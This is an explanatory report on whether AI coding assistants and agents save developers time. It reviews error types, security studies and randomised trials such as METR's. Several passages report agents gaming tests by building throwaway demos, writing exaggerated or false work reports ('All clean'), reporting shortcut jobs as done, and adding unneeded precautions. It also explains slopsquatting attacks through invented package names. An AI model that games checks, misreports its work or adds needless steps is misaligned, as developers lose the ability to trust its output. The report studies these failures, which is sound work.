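On a day above 24 hours, a person finished more work than anyone could have done by hand in a day, even without sleep. In Epoch's headline comparison, a rise from 2% to 8%, the starting figure is based on only two such days in the spring of 2025. The later quarters are firmer evidence, and they show the rise beginning only in 2026, which agrees with the accounts of programmers who changed their minds around then.

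Epoch also calls its figures an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently, and would not have spent those 24 hours. The three models ranked the changes in nearly the same order, but for the typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The count leaves out days on which a contributor had no merged work, so the share of all working days would be smaller. Even for these engineers, who build the agent and were working on its own code, three days in four in the latest quarter came to less than twelve hours of unassisted work.

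## Errors that look right, and the time it takes to catch them

Estimates of the time AI saves usually treat a change as finished once a developer accepts it. But some accepted changes are wrong, and someone has to find them. The main technical argument of developers who refuse AI coding assistants is that finding these errors uses up the time saved on typing.

A language model writes whatever is likely to come next, so its wrong code has the same tidy layout, sensible names and helpful comments as its correct code. A colleague who was unsure about something may leave a clumsy name or a question in the pull request, and reviewers learn to slow down there. Generated code has fewer such clues, so reviewers have to read all of it with equal care. Tsonev (2026) argues in *The naked truth about AI-assisted coding* that "almost right" code is harder to review than obviously wrong code.

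Reading code is also slow in itself, because the reader has to reconstruct the writer's reasons for each line. In 2025 the developer Miguel Grinberg wrote that reviewing another person's code takes at least as long as writing it. Ptacek (tptacek on Hacker News), who had spent years reading code closely for security flaws, replied that this sounded roughly true, but that the simple, tedious code agents write best doesn't need such close reading. Less experienced developers may find even this lighter reading hard. *Read Less, Steer More* (ezyang, 2026) describes coaching juniors who found that agents demanded far more skill at reading code than their old way of working had.

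Grinberg and Ptacek agree about how much time careful reading takes but disagree about how much code needs it, which depends on the errors the code may contain.

### What goes wrong in generated code

Invented functions usually cause an error when the program runs, but invented packages are more dangerous. A package is ready-made code that a program installs by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and almost anyone can register an unused name there. An attacker can ask popular models for code, collect the package names they invent, and publish malware under one of them. The next developer who follows the model's suggestion installs the malware and sees no error. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

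In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026 and checked the package names in the answers against the registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package mentions referred to packages that did not exist. The same 104 nonexistent names appeared in answers from all five models. Within about six months, roughly 1% of all the nonexistent names had been registered, at least one of them with malware.

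The best-known earlier count, a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues, covered 16 models from 2023 and 2024. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), it found that 19.7% of the package names were invented, including 205,474 different names. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones, so the leading commercial models have improved only a little since. Small models that run on a developer's own computer still do worse. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), about 11% of the 823 package names from such models did not exist, and a similar number existed but looked suspicious.

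Churilov tested models without an agent's tools. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can correct itself, but it gets no error if an attacker has already registered the name.

A missed edge case gives no error message either. An edge case is an unusual but legitimate input. Suppose a developer asks for a function that lists a subscriber's monthly billing dates, and the assistant returns this:

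```python
from dateutil.relativedelta import relativedelta

def billing_dates(start, months):
    """Return one billing date per month, beginning with the start date."""
    dates = []
    due = start
    for _ in range(months):
        dates.append(due)
        due = due + relativedelta(months=1)
    return dates
```

The function reads well, uses a real date library, and gives the right dates for a customer who signs up on 15 January. But a customer who signs up on 31 January 2026 gets 31 January, 28 February, 28 March and 28 April. February has no 31st, so the library moves the date back to the 28th, and the loop continues from the 28th. Adding the right number of months to the original start date each time fixes the error.

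Each line looks correct on its own, and a reviewer has to think of the 31st to see the mistake. A person could easily write the same bug, but refusers argue that whoever writes the loop has a chance to think about short months, whereas the reviewer sees a finished function that seems to need no thought.

When an assistant misreads a requirement, the code does something reasonable but different from what was asked. Asked for all customers who have not ordered in the past 90 days, an assistant might leave out people who have never ordered, since they have no last order to compare with. Whether that is right depends on what the list is for. Such errors seem to be common. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, examined 239 stages that started from sound code and ended with the agent's own tests passing but hidden tests failing. The agent's checks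 had touched every stated requirement. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of these failures, and a missed case or partial implementation for another 24.3%.

Other changes are sound by themselves but clash with the rest of the program. An agent might write a new function to format prices although the program already has one. Both work until the company starts selling in Japan, where prices have no decimals, and a colleague updates only one of them. A reviewer who reads only the change won't notice the duplication unless they already know the other function exists.

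Agents also add code that is harmless but takes time to read. In *ParanoiaEval*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in which the instructions or the existing code showed that a precaution, such as backing up a file the program can regenerate, was unnecessary. Depending on the model and tool, the agents took an unneeded precaution in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs. In a follow-up study with 20 developers, such precautions lowered satisfaction by 1.27 points on a five-point scale.

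Security holes are especially hard to notice by using a program, because ordinary users rarely trigger them. For example, a web form might insert whatever a visitor types directly into a database command. The form would work for ordinary input, but an attacker could type a fragment of a command and the database would run it.

### When checking takes longer than writing

For a single task, the balance comes down to five quantities:

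Time saved = W − (S + R + pF)

W is the time it takes to write the code by hand, S is the time to instruct the assistant and wait for it, and R is the time to check the result. The chance that the result needs rework is p, and F is how long the rework takes. In the earlier formula for delegation, S and R were a single term, every failure meant starting again by hand, and p was the chance of success.

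Here are two invented cases, in minutes:

| | Boilerplate | Delicate change in familiar code |
|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand (W) | 30 | 40 |
| Instructing and waiting (S) | 3 | 10 |
| Checking (R) | 4 | 25 |
| Chance of rework (p) | 10% | 35% |
| Length of rework (F) | 10 | 40 |
| Expected time with the assistant | 8 | 49 |
| Time saved | 22 | −9 |

The assistant would save 13 minutes on the boilerplate even if every attempt needed rework. On the delicate change, an assistant that never made a mistake would save only 5 minutes, because the developer would still spend 35 minutes explaining the task and checking the result. If the chance of rework is more than one in eight, using the assistant takes longer than making the change by hand. A better model lowers p, but it doesn't lower R unless the developer decides to check less.

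In *Let's talk about LLMs*, James Bennett, a web developer who sees little gain from AI, quotes a similar case from the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale. The executive imagines an assistant that writes code in 3 minutes instead of 30 and a developer who spends the other 27 minutes reviewing it, which saves no time even before any rework.

The formula so far leaves out errors the developer misses. Suppose the assistant adds a 1% chance of a missed error that later takes ten hours to trace and repair. This adds 0.01 × 600 = 6 minutes on average, so using the assistant for the boilerplate still saves 16 minutes. If the error exposes customers' addresses and takes 100 hours to deal with, it adds 60 minutes on average, and using the assistant takes 38 minutes longer than writing the boilerplate by hand. The 1% covers only the added risk, since handwritten code contains missed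 errors too.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) proposes reporting how much time would have to be lost to each missed error to cancel out the time the assistant saves. This is the time saved per task divided by the extra missed errors per task. For the boilerplate, it is 22 ÷ 0.01 = 2,200 minutes, or about 37 hours. A team that expects to lose less time than that to a typical missed error would save time overall by using the assistant.

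Lijo also works out how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a developer takes five minutes on average to find an existing defect, fixing it now takes 10 minutes, and missing it adds 600 minutes of work later. If a share q of drafts contain a defect, the first minute of checking has a probability of about q/5 of finding one, which saves 590 minutes. That minute saves more time than it takes if q × 590/5 is more than 1, so checking is worthwhile when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. It remains worthwhile until the share of drafts with an undetected defect has fallen to 0.85%.

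One consequence is that a more accurate model lets the developer stop sooner but leaves just as many errors in the finished work, until the model is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time. Another is that overconfidence makes developers appear faster. If a model is wrong in more than 8.5% of drafts and the developer thinks it is ten times as accurate as it is, the developer finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner but loses 33.5 minutes overall, counting the time lost to missed errors. These figures depend on Lijo's assumptions about how people search for defects. Under the alternatives Lijo tried, overconfidence either made work faster and worse or left it unchanged. Lijo's experiment used an AI reviewer instead of people, so it provides little evidence about how developers behave.

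Users who gain little from assistants give reasons that fit the formula. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 users at one technology company from May 2025 for *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*. Thirteen saw little or no productivity gain. One reason was that a prompt detailed enough to produce accurate code was no easier to write than the code itself, which makes S large. Another was that the output contained errors, left out important features or ignored the program's standard practices, which raises R and p. The assistants managed boilerplate but not custom or complex logic, and some users found debugging harder than before. A few worked in languages or editors that the assistant did not support.

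The reasons are more reliable than the count. Vukovic and colleagues also state that the 44 people who reported a gain of at least 25% were 97.8% of those who answered the question. Only 45 people therefore answered it, so as many as 12 of the 13 may have skipped it. The survey also took place before agents became common.

### How often agents are wrong

Some critics are far too harsh on current AI coding agents when the work is a single, well-specified task. Hackaday's *Revisiting Using AI Coding Assistants* (2026) claims that generated code is as likely to be completely wrong as correct, and that users can never come to trust it. That was fair for older tools on difficult work. But AI systems solved fewer than 14% of real coding tasks in early 2024, and the best models solved more than 75% by late 2025, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

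Agents do much worse when nobody checks their work between tasks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026), who work at Amazon, tested ten agents on 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from the history of 140 open-source Python projects. Hidden tests checked the code after each request, but the agent never saw the results and started the next request from the code it had left.

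| What Cuadron and Gupta measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests taken one at a time | 95% completed on average |
| Requests within an unattended chain | 66–84% completed, depending on the agent |
| Chains that ended with every test passing | 51% on average, 67% for the best agent |
| Chains with no failure at any point | 39% on average |

At a failure rate of 5% per request, the chance of getting through 20 requests without a failure is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which is close to the 39% in the last row. Errors also led to further errors, since requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code. For nine of the ten agents, the most common error was breaking something outside the request.

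Code that had passed the hidden tests was almost as good to build on as the developers' own, with an average difference of one percentage point. So the damage came mainly from unnoticed errors, and much less from any general weakness in generated code. Some of the failures may have come from missing details in the specifications, which models wrote and no person has reviewed in full.

### Security holes

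AI-generated code does worse on security tests than on tests of whether it works. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) puts the average security pass rate at 56% across the more than 100 models it has tracked. Veracode sells tools that check code for security flaws, so it benefits from alarming figures. The average is weak evidence for Veracode's claim that progress has stalled, because new models would barely change an average over so many. The newest models' scores are better evidence. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 11 new models on 80 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 68%, and six others scored between 50% and 53%.

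Veracode tested the models on tasks where security mattered, without giving them agent tools or security instructions. The 44% failure rate is therefore not the share of all generated code that has a security flaw, and the press release gives no score for human programmers on the same tasks. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a similar figure, 55.8% of answers to 500 prompts containing vulnerable code, but most of its seven models were small or already old.

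Agents seem to do better, but not well enough for developers to skip checking their code. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), an agent wrote 28 backends, the parts of websites that run on a server, and the researchers then attacked them. When the instructions didn't mention security, 23 backends worked and 16 of those withstood the attacks. With a security reminder written to match the tests, 18 worked and 15 of those were secure. The reminder raised the share of working backends that were secure, but not the number that both worked and were secure. With so few backends, a difference of one or two could be chance.

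Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, investigated one cause of such holes. They removed code from real C and C++ programs, at places where an earlier version had contained a known flaw, and asked agents to fill the gap. Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the program included the necessary safety check and one in which it did not.

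All five agents copied security flaws from similar code already in the program. Their code was secure 35.4 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure, and the share of secure code from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%. Reviewers usually want new code to follow a program's conventions, but here that spread the flaws. Warning the agents about copying bugs or reminding them about security narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The researchers picked places where a serious mistake was possible, so these rates don't apply to everyday code. The results do suggest that the same agent writes less secure code for a team with an old, flawed program than for a team with a clean one.

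### What automatic checks catch and miss

Users reply that a person doesn't have to do most of this checking, because agents test their own code and fix many errors before the developer sees them. Real Python, a tutorial site, recommends adding strict type checking, which rejects code that puts text where a number belongs, and branch coverage, which measures how many of the possible paths through a program the tests have run. *How I ensure AI agents actually help in my personal projects* recommends writing tests before code, and describes working in small steps and always reviewing the main changes. In the formula, automatic checks lower p, and small changes lower R.

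Handwritten code has bugs too. The programmer known as Glyph argues in *What Is Code Review For?* that people are bad at catching bugs by reading code, whoever wrote it, and that teams should strengthen their automatic checks. Dan Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, thinks reaching a given level of quality takes less effort than ever, although software seems to be getting worse.

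Automatic checks can miss the error in the billing function. Its types are correct, and a single test that starts on 15 January runs every line, but only a test that starts on the 29th, 30th or 31st exposes the error. An agent may well write such a test, but if it writes the function first and copies the expected result from the function's output, the test will pass only if the function returns 28 March, the wrong date. Tsonev warns that generated tests often check what the code does instead of what it should do. In *FeatureArc*, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests.

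Bennett describes how the internet company Cloudflare used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for websites. One agent reviewed each change and another addressed its comments. By Bennett's account, the first public release could not run even the default Next.js application and had security holes, partly because the team had chosen features first and then copied only the tests that went with them. They therefore missed older tests that guarded against rare, dangerous failures.

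Good tests can also give misleading results. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that had to build a software library (code for other programs to use). When the agents could run the tests, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. The tests passed, but the developer didn't have a working library.

Developers could have a second agent review the code, but Cuadron and Gupta found that agents judged finished work correctly only 53% of the time. Lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, and strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Agents seemed to do better in Sun and colleagues' study, where they identified the security hole in 69.9% of their own flawed code when asked about bugs. But they reviewed only flawed code, so a model that reported bugs everywhere would also have scored well. They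 rarely raised the problem unprompted, and the share of closing messages that warned of it ranged from 0% to 11.8%.

An agent's summary of its work can also mislead developers who rely on it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real sessions with records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went further than the records supported. One agent wrote "All clean" after a formatting check, although it had filtered the output down to a line that could not show whether there were errors. Another assured a user that a plugin would start normally, based on a test that had used a stand-in for the real service, but the plugin still hung.

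Most of these reports described real work but exaggerated what it had achieved. Outright pretence appears less common. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested whether 14 combinations of model and tool would take a shortcut and report the job as done. Most never did so in 12 runs, but OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI did it twice.

Yang and colleagues also measured how long problems took to resolve in a separate set of cases, where users had challenged a false claim and the agent had admitted it. On average, this took 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of agent activity (median 5.6 minutes), not counting the time users spent reading and thinking between messages. Developers can avoid some of this by running the tests themselves, which takes a minute or two in a well-tested program and much longer in one with few tests.

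## Trials that time developers with and without AI

Trials time developers doing comparable work with and without AI, while surveys and transcripts can only estimate how long the work would have taken without it. Published results range from 56% less time with AI to 19% more, largely because the trials tested different people, tasks and tools.

### How a randomised trial works

Suppose a developer's records show that tasks took one hour on average with an assistant and three without. The assistant may have saved two hours per task, or the developer may have used it only for the easy ones. A randomised trial uses chance, such as a coin flip, to decide whether the developer may use AI on each task. AI is then as likely to be allowed on hard tasks as on easy ones, so over many tasks the two groups are about equally difficult, and a large difference in time probably comes from the AI.

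Researchers can randomise either tasks or developers. If they randomise tasks, each developer works both with and without AI, so differences in speed between developers matter little. But participants must accept doing about half of their tasks without AI. If they randomise developers, some get the tool for all their work and the rest go without. Companies can do this while introducing a new tool, but differences between developers then make the result less precise, so the trial needs far more participants.

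The researchers must also decide what people work on. Giving everyone the same task makes their times easier to compare, but the result may hold only for that task. Developers' own work is more realistic but varies much more in length and difficulty.

Most trials report a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If the interval runs from 10% less time to 5% more, the tool may have sped developers up or slowed them down. Percentage changes in time and speed also differ, since 20% less time means working 1.25 times as fast.

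### Trials of autocomplete

The most widely quoted figure comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They paid 95 freelance developers, recruited through Upwork, to write an HTTP server (a program that answers requests from web browsers) in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Developers with GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, took 55.8% less time than those without it. Those with less programming experience, older programmers and those who programmed for more hours a day gained the most.

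*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports a wide confidence interval for the estimate, from 21% to 89%. If those percentages are time saved, the developers could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 9 times as fast.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues tested Copilot in the ordinary work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in a study published in *Management Science*. According to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), developers with access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained the most. If they worked the same hours as before, each task took about 21% less time, a much smaller saving than in the HTTP server trial.

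The gains may also have differed between the companies. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites another paper by Cui and colleagues, in which Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. Both ranges are below 26%, so either the third company gained much more or the two papers estimated the effect differently.

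Google ran its own trial in the summer of 2024. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers one complex task of the kind they might do at work. Those who had three of Google's AI features took about 21% less time than those who didn't, though the confidence interval was wide. As in the Copilot trial, people who spent more of their day on code gained more.

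In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR argue that these trials have two weaknesses. Writing a basic HTTP server is unlike most software work, and the code probably resembles much of what models train on. Pull request counts may overstate AI's benefit, because developers using it might split the same work into more, smaller requests.

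### METR's early-2025 trial

METR designed a trial to avoid both problems. It recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split anything longer than two hours into smaller tasks. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on the task. Because the task was fixed before the flip, developers couldn't make AI look productive by splitting their work differently afterwards.

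On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they didn't expect it to help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in chat and an agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR gave them a Cursor subscription and basic training. Developers submitted their work for code review as usual, reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes reviewers requested, and typically recorded their screens.

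The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues compared them with this equation:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Including F corrects for task difficulty. By chance, the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder, so a plain comparison of averages gives 34% more time with AI. After the correction, β is about 0.174, and e^0.174 is 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer.

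#### The gap between felt and measured speed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues also described the experiment to economists and machine learning experts, who were even more optimistic. For a task that takes 60 minutes without AI, the figures work out as follows:

| Source of the figure | Time with AI |
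|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the task | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 71 minutes |

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, but they were wrong about how AI would affect how long the tasks took. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

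Part of the reason may be that working with AI takes less effort. In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and some of it writing prompts, waiting and reading the output. They were also idle slightly more often. One developer said the work "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests they got something from it besides speed. Developers also never do the same task twice, so they have little to compare their impressions with.

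#### Why AI might have slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found some evidence for five:

- **Too much optimism.** Nobody had to use AI, so a developer who noticed that it was slower could simply have stopped. They kept using it because they thought it was helping.
- **Familiar work.** AI slowed developers down more on tasks they already knew how to do. One who maintained a specialised part of a project said "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".
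- **Large, old projects.** Developers reported that the tools sometimes edited unrelated code, and that finding and undoing these edits took time.
- **Unreliable output.** Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions they got in Cursor. All of them had to modify AI-generated code, and 56% often had to make major changes.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** A developer might know that one odd-looking line has to stay so that older data still works, while the model has no record of this.

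In the earlier formula for time saved, these developers had a small W (they wrote code quickly by hand), a large S (they had to explain a lot to get useful output), and a high p (they often had to redo that output).

Checking AI output explains less of the slowdown than refusers might expect. In the recordings, developers with AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up output, or around 6 of the 71 minutes in the table. The slowdown was 11 minutes, so checking can't explain all of it, even if the tools saved no time on anything else. Waiting for output took another 4%.

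The data did not support other explanations for the slowdown. Developers used AI in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was not allowed. Timing tasks from the recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own reports on the same tasks. Unfinished tasks don't explain the result, since developers who finished all their assigned tasks were still slowed down by 21%. Most developers also used some of the best models available at the time, so outdated models were not the cause.

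#### Criticisms

The trial had only 16 developers. Becker and colleagues calculated their confidence interval as if the tasks were independent, but found that it widens somewhat when they also allow for chance in which developers took part. Because the lower end is only 2%, a wider interval could include zero.

A LessWrong post, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, takes the criticism further by treating the trial as one of many that researchers could have run in different settings. If the true effect varied between settings as much as it does in medicine and economics, repeated trials could produce anything from 55% less time to 193% more, and the chance that AI slows developers on average would be 66–79%. These estimates depend heavily on the variation assumed from other fields, but they are a good reason not to apply the 19% to everyone.

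The setting was also unusual, since few professionals have spent five years on one very large project. Becker and colleagues say that their results are consistent with big gains on small, new projects or in unfamiliar code. In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture more generally that AI saves time on new code but saves little or adds time on mature code. This conjecture would explain most of the disagreement between trials, but they know of no study designed to test it.

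Critics can also argue that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools well, as only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues saw no improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours was roughly 25% faster with AI, which supporters of AI tools could take as a sign that skill comes later. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, reported having had over 100 hours of experience. With both included, the gain for experienced users is close to zero, but two people are too few to draw a conclusion from.

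Developers who relied heavily on AI may have been less willing to join a trial that took it away for half their tasks. One participant said afterward that they would probably not take part again for this reason. By the end of 2025, this reluctance had become a serious problem.

### METR's late-2025 trial

METR started another trial in August 2025, while agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Ten of the developers had taken part in the early-2025 trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. As before, developers submitted their tasks first, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI.

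| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

For the returning developers, a task that takes an hour by hand would have taken about 71 minutes with AI in the first trial and about 49 in late 2025. Some of that change may come from who returned, because six of the original developers aren't in the later group. Both intervals for late 2025 include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI saved time.

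The table does not support the idea that AI helps mainly with new code. The new developers had smaller and younger projects, and they saved less time than the returning developers. But the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

#### Tasks that never entered the trial

METR considers these data an unreliable signal of AI's effect, mainly because of which developers and tasks were included. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

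This can distort the result. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. With AI, five of them take 0.9 hours each and the other five take 0.3 hours each.

| Tasks the developer submits | Time by hand | Time with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10 hours | 6 hours | 40% |
| Eight, holding back two of the 0.3-hour tasks | 8 hours | 5.4 hours | 32.5% |
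| Five, holding back every 0.3-hour task | 5 hours | 4.5 hours | 10% |

The true saving is 40% in every row. Randomisation can't correct the error, because chance only divides the tasks that developers submit.

The size of the distortion depends on how many tasks are missing, which METR's survey doesn't establish. The 30–50% counts a developer who held back one task the same as one who held back most of them. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but that the missing people include the most active users of AI.

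METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound on the true gain. This assumes that developers withheld the tasks on which AI would actually have saved the most time. But they chose those tasks by how much time they expected AI to save, and in early 2025 developers' expectations were badly wrong.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimates that AI cut completion time by 6% across the whole late-2025 sample. It cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. Developers could therefore predict to some extent where AI would help, which gives METR's argument some support. The difference is modest, though, and TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference. The analysis also leaves out any tasks that developers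 never submitted, which may include those they expected AI to help with most.

TFD also tried a rough adjustment for the missing data. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled the ones in the trial that gained the most, AI would save about 20% of the time overall, making developers 1.25 times as fast. That is far below the threefold gain that the median respondent reported in METR's 2026 survey. But TFD could only extrapolate from people who took part, and the most successful of them saved an estimated 25% of their time. The adjustment would miss anyone who stayed away because AI had made them several times as fast.

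One effect could work in the opposite direction. According to *cyborg evals*, another LessWrong post, software engineers have become so used to AI that they now work more slowly without it than they did before they used it. If so, part of the time saving measured in late 2025 comes from a slower baseline. The trial would still show what an AI user loses by giving up the tools, but it would overstate how much faster the user is than a developer who never depended on them, which is the comparison someone needs when deciding whether to start using AI.

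#### Other problems with the measurements

METR cut developers' pay from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50 in the second, which probably made them less willing to do tedious work by hand. This makes the trials harder to compare, because some of the reluctance to give up AI may have been due to the lower pay.

Agents also made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. If a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for the 40 minutes it runs, and spends 10 minutes checking the result, the task takes an hour from start to finish but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. If the same task takes 45 minutes by hand, AI either adds 15 minutes or saves 25, depending on which figure the developer records. Developers who ran several agents at once told METR they struggled to work out how long tasks took.

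Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI would be too low, and AI would look less useful than it was. For example, someone with a one-hour task and a five-hour task to do without AI averages three hours if they finish both, but one hour if they drop the longer one.

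In other cases, the work changed. Some developers wrote more tests or documentation when they had AI, or noticed a difference in code quality. Others took on different kinds of tasks because agents were good at them. The time saved is then a weaker measure of the work's value, a problem that task substitution also causes in surveys.

METR still thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, partly because of what participants told its researchers. It regards the trial as very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

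METR has considered several new designs. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop people from picking tasks to suit the trial, but heavy AI users would be even less likely to join if they might have to do all their work without AI. METR could also give everyone the same task, as Peng and colleagues did.

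### Comparisons in 2026

In its pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, METR gave participants eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model). METR randomly assigned them to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

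Everyone in the pilot had AI, so nobody had a reason to decline to take part for fear of losing it. But the pilot measures only how much faster people work with the newer model than with the older one. People could be 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6 and still gain little over using no AI, if Opus 4.6 made them slower than working by hand on this task. Multiplying 1.8 by the savings in the late-2025 trial would also be wrong, because those came from different tasks and a mixture of tools. The task also suits agents unusually well, since an agent can run the script after each change and see whether it got faster.

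Few studies compare current agents with no AI. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) describes a small comparison at AKE Technologies, a company that programs industrial robots. On two days, eight weeks apart, four engineers did six kinds of task that AKE's team leader took from real projects. Each task was expected to take 30–60 minutes. Every engineer did each kind once with an agent and once without, and the tasks differed between the two days so that nobody could reuse an earlier solution.

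The agent didn't make the engineers faster or improve how well their programs worked, except on one task, which was to write the robot's movements between every pair of a set of positions, in both directions. With eight positions, this means 56 short, nearly identical routines, which are slow to type and quick to check. The other tasks, such as finding planted errors or stacking batteries, required more understanding of how the robot moves, and the agent couldn't see the simulation that engineers use to check its movements.

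Four people can't support a general conclusion, and Fares and Herbold don't claim one. The model was also weaker than those most professionals use. AKE couldn't send its confidential customer data to an outside service, so the researchers ran the Claude Code software with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, on a local server. The result may be more relevant to companies with similar rules than to those that can use the best models.

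The engineers did better with the agent on the second day, especially at following AKE's programming standards. At first, they often gave the agent even trivial changes and made little use of commands the researchers had prepared. For the second day, the researchers set up the agent to use the robot language's manual automatically. Practice and the better setup probably both helped, but the study can't separate their effects. A company that abandons an agent after one day may be reacting to its own inexperience with the tool.

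Some researchers no longer use a comparison group without AI. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small game with either an agent or a chatbot that could give only short, generic pieces of code. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. The researchers chose a limited chatbot instead of a ban on AI partly because participants in such studies often break the ban by using tools such as ChatGPT. Both systems ran on GPT-4.1, an older model. The study mainly aimed to test how well the students understood their code.

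### What researchers count as productivity

Even perfectly run trials could reach different results, because they measure different things. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants since 2023 and found 187 different measures of productivity or something related to it. A typical study used only five.

Researchers measured time in several ways. Some timed people directly, while others asked them to estimate a percentage, rate their agreement with a statement, or describe their experience in an interview. Studies that set out to measure productivity mostly looked at time and output, and rarely at satisfaction or well-being. Wittig and colleagues found the studies too different to combine into one average effect.

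The trials above show the same problem on a smaller scale:

| Trial | What the researchers measured | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Time to write one small program | 55.8% less |
| Cui and colleagues | Number of tasks completed at work | 26% more |
| Paradis and colleagues | Time to finish one complex task | About 21% less |
| METR, early 2025 | Time for developers' own tasks, including changes after review | 19% more |
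| METR, November 2026 | Time to reach the older model's eight-hour result | 1.8 times as fast as with the older model |

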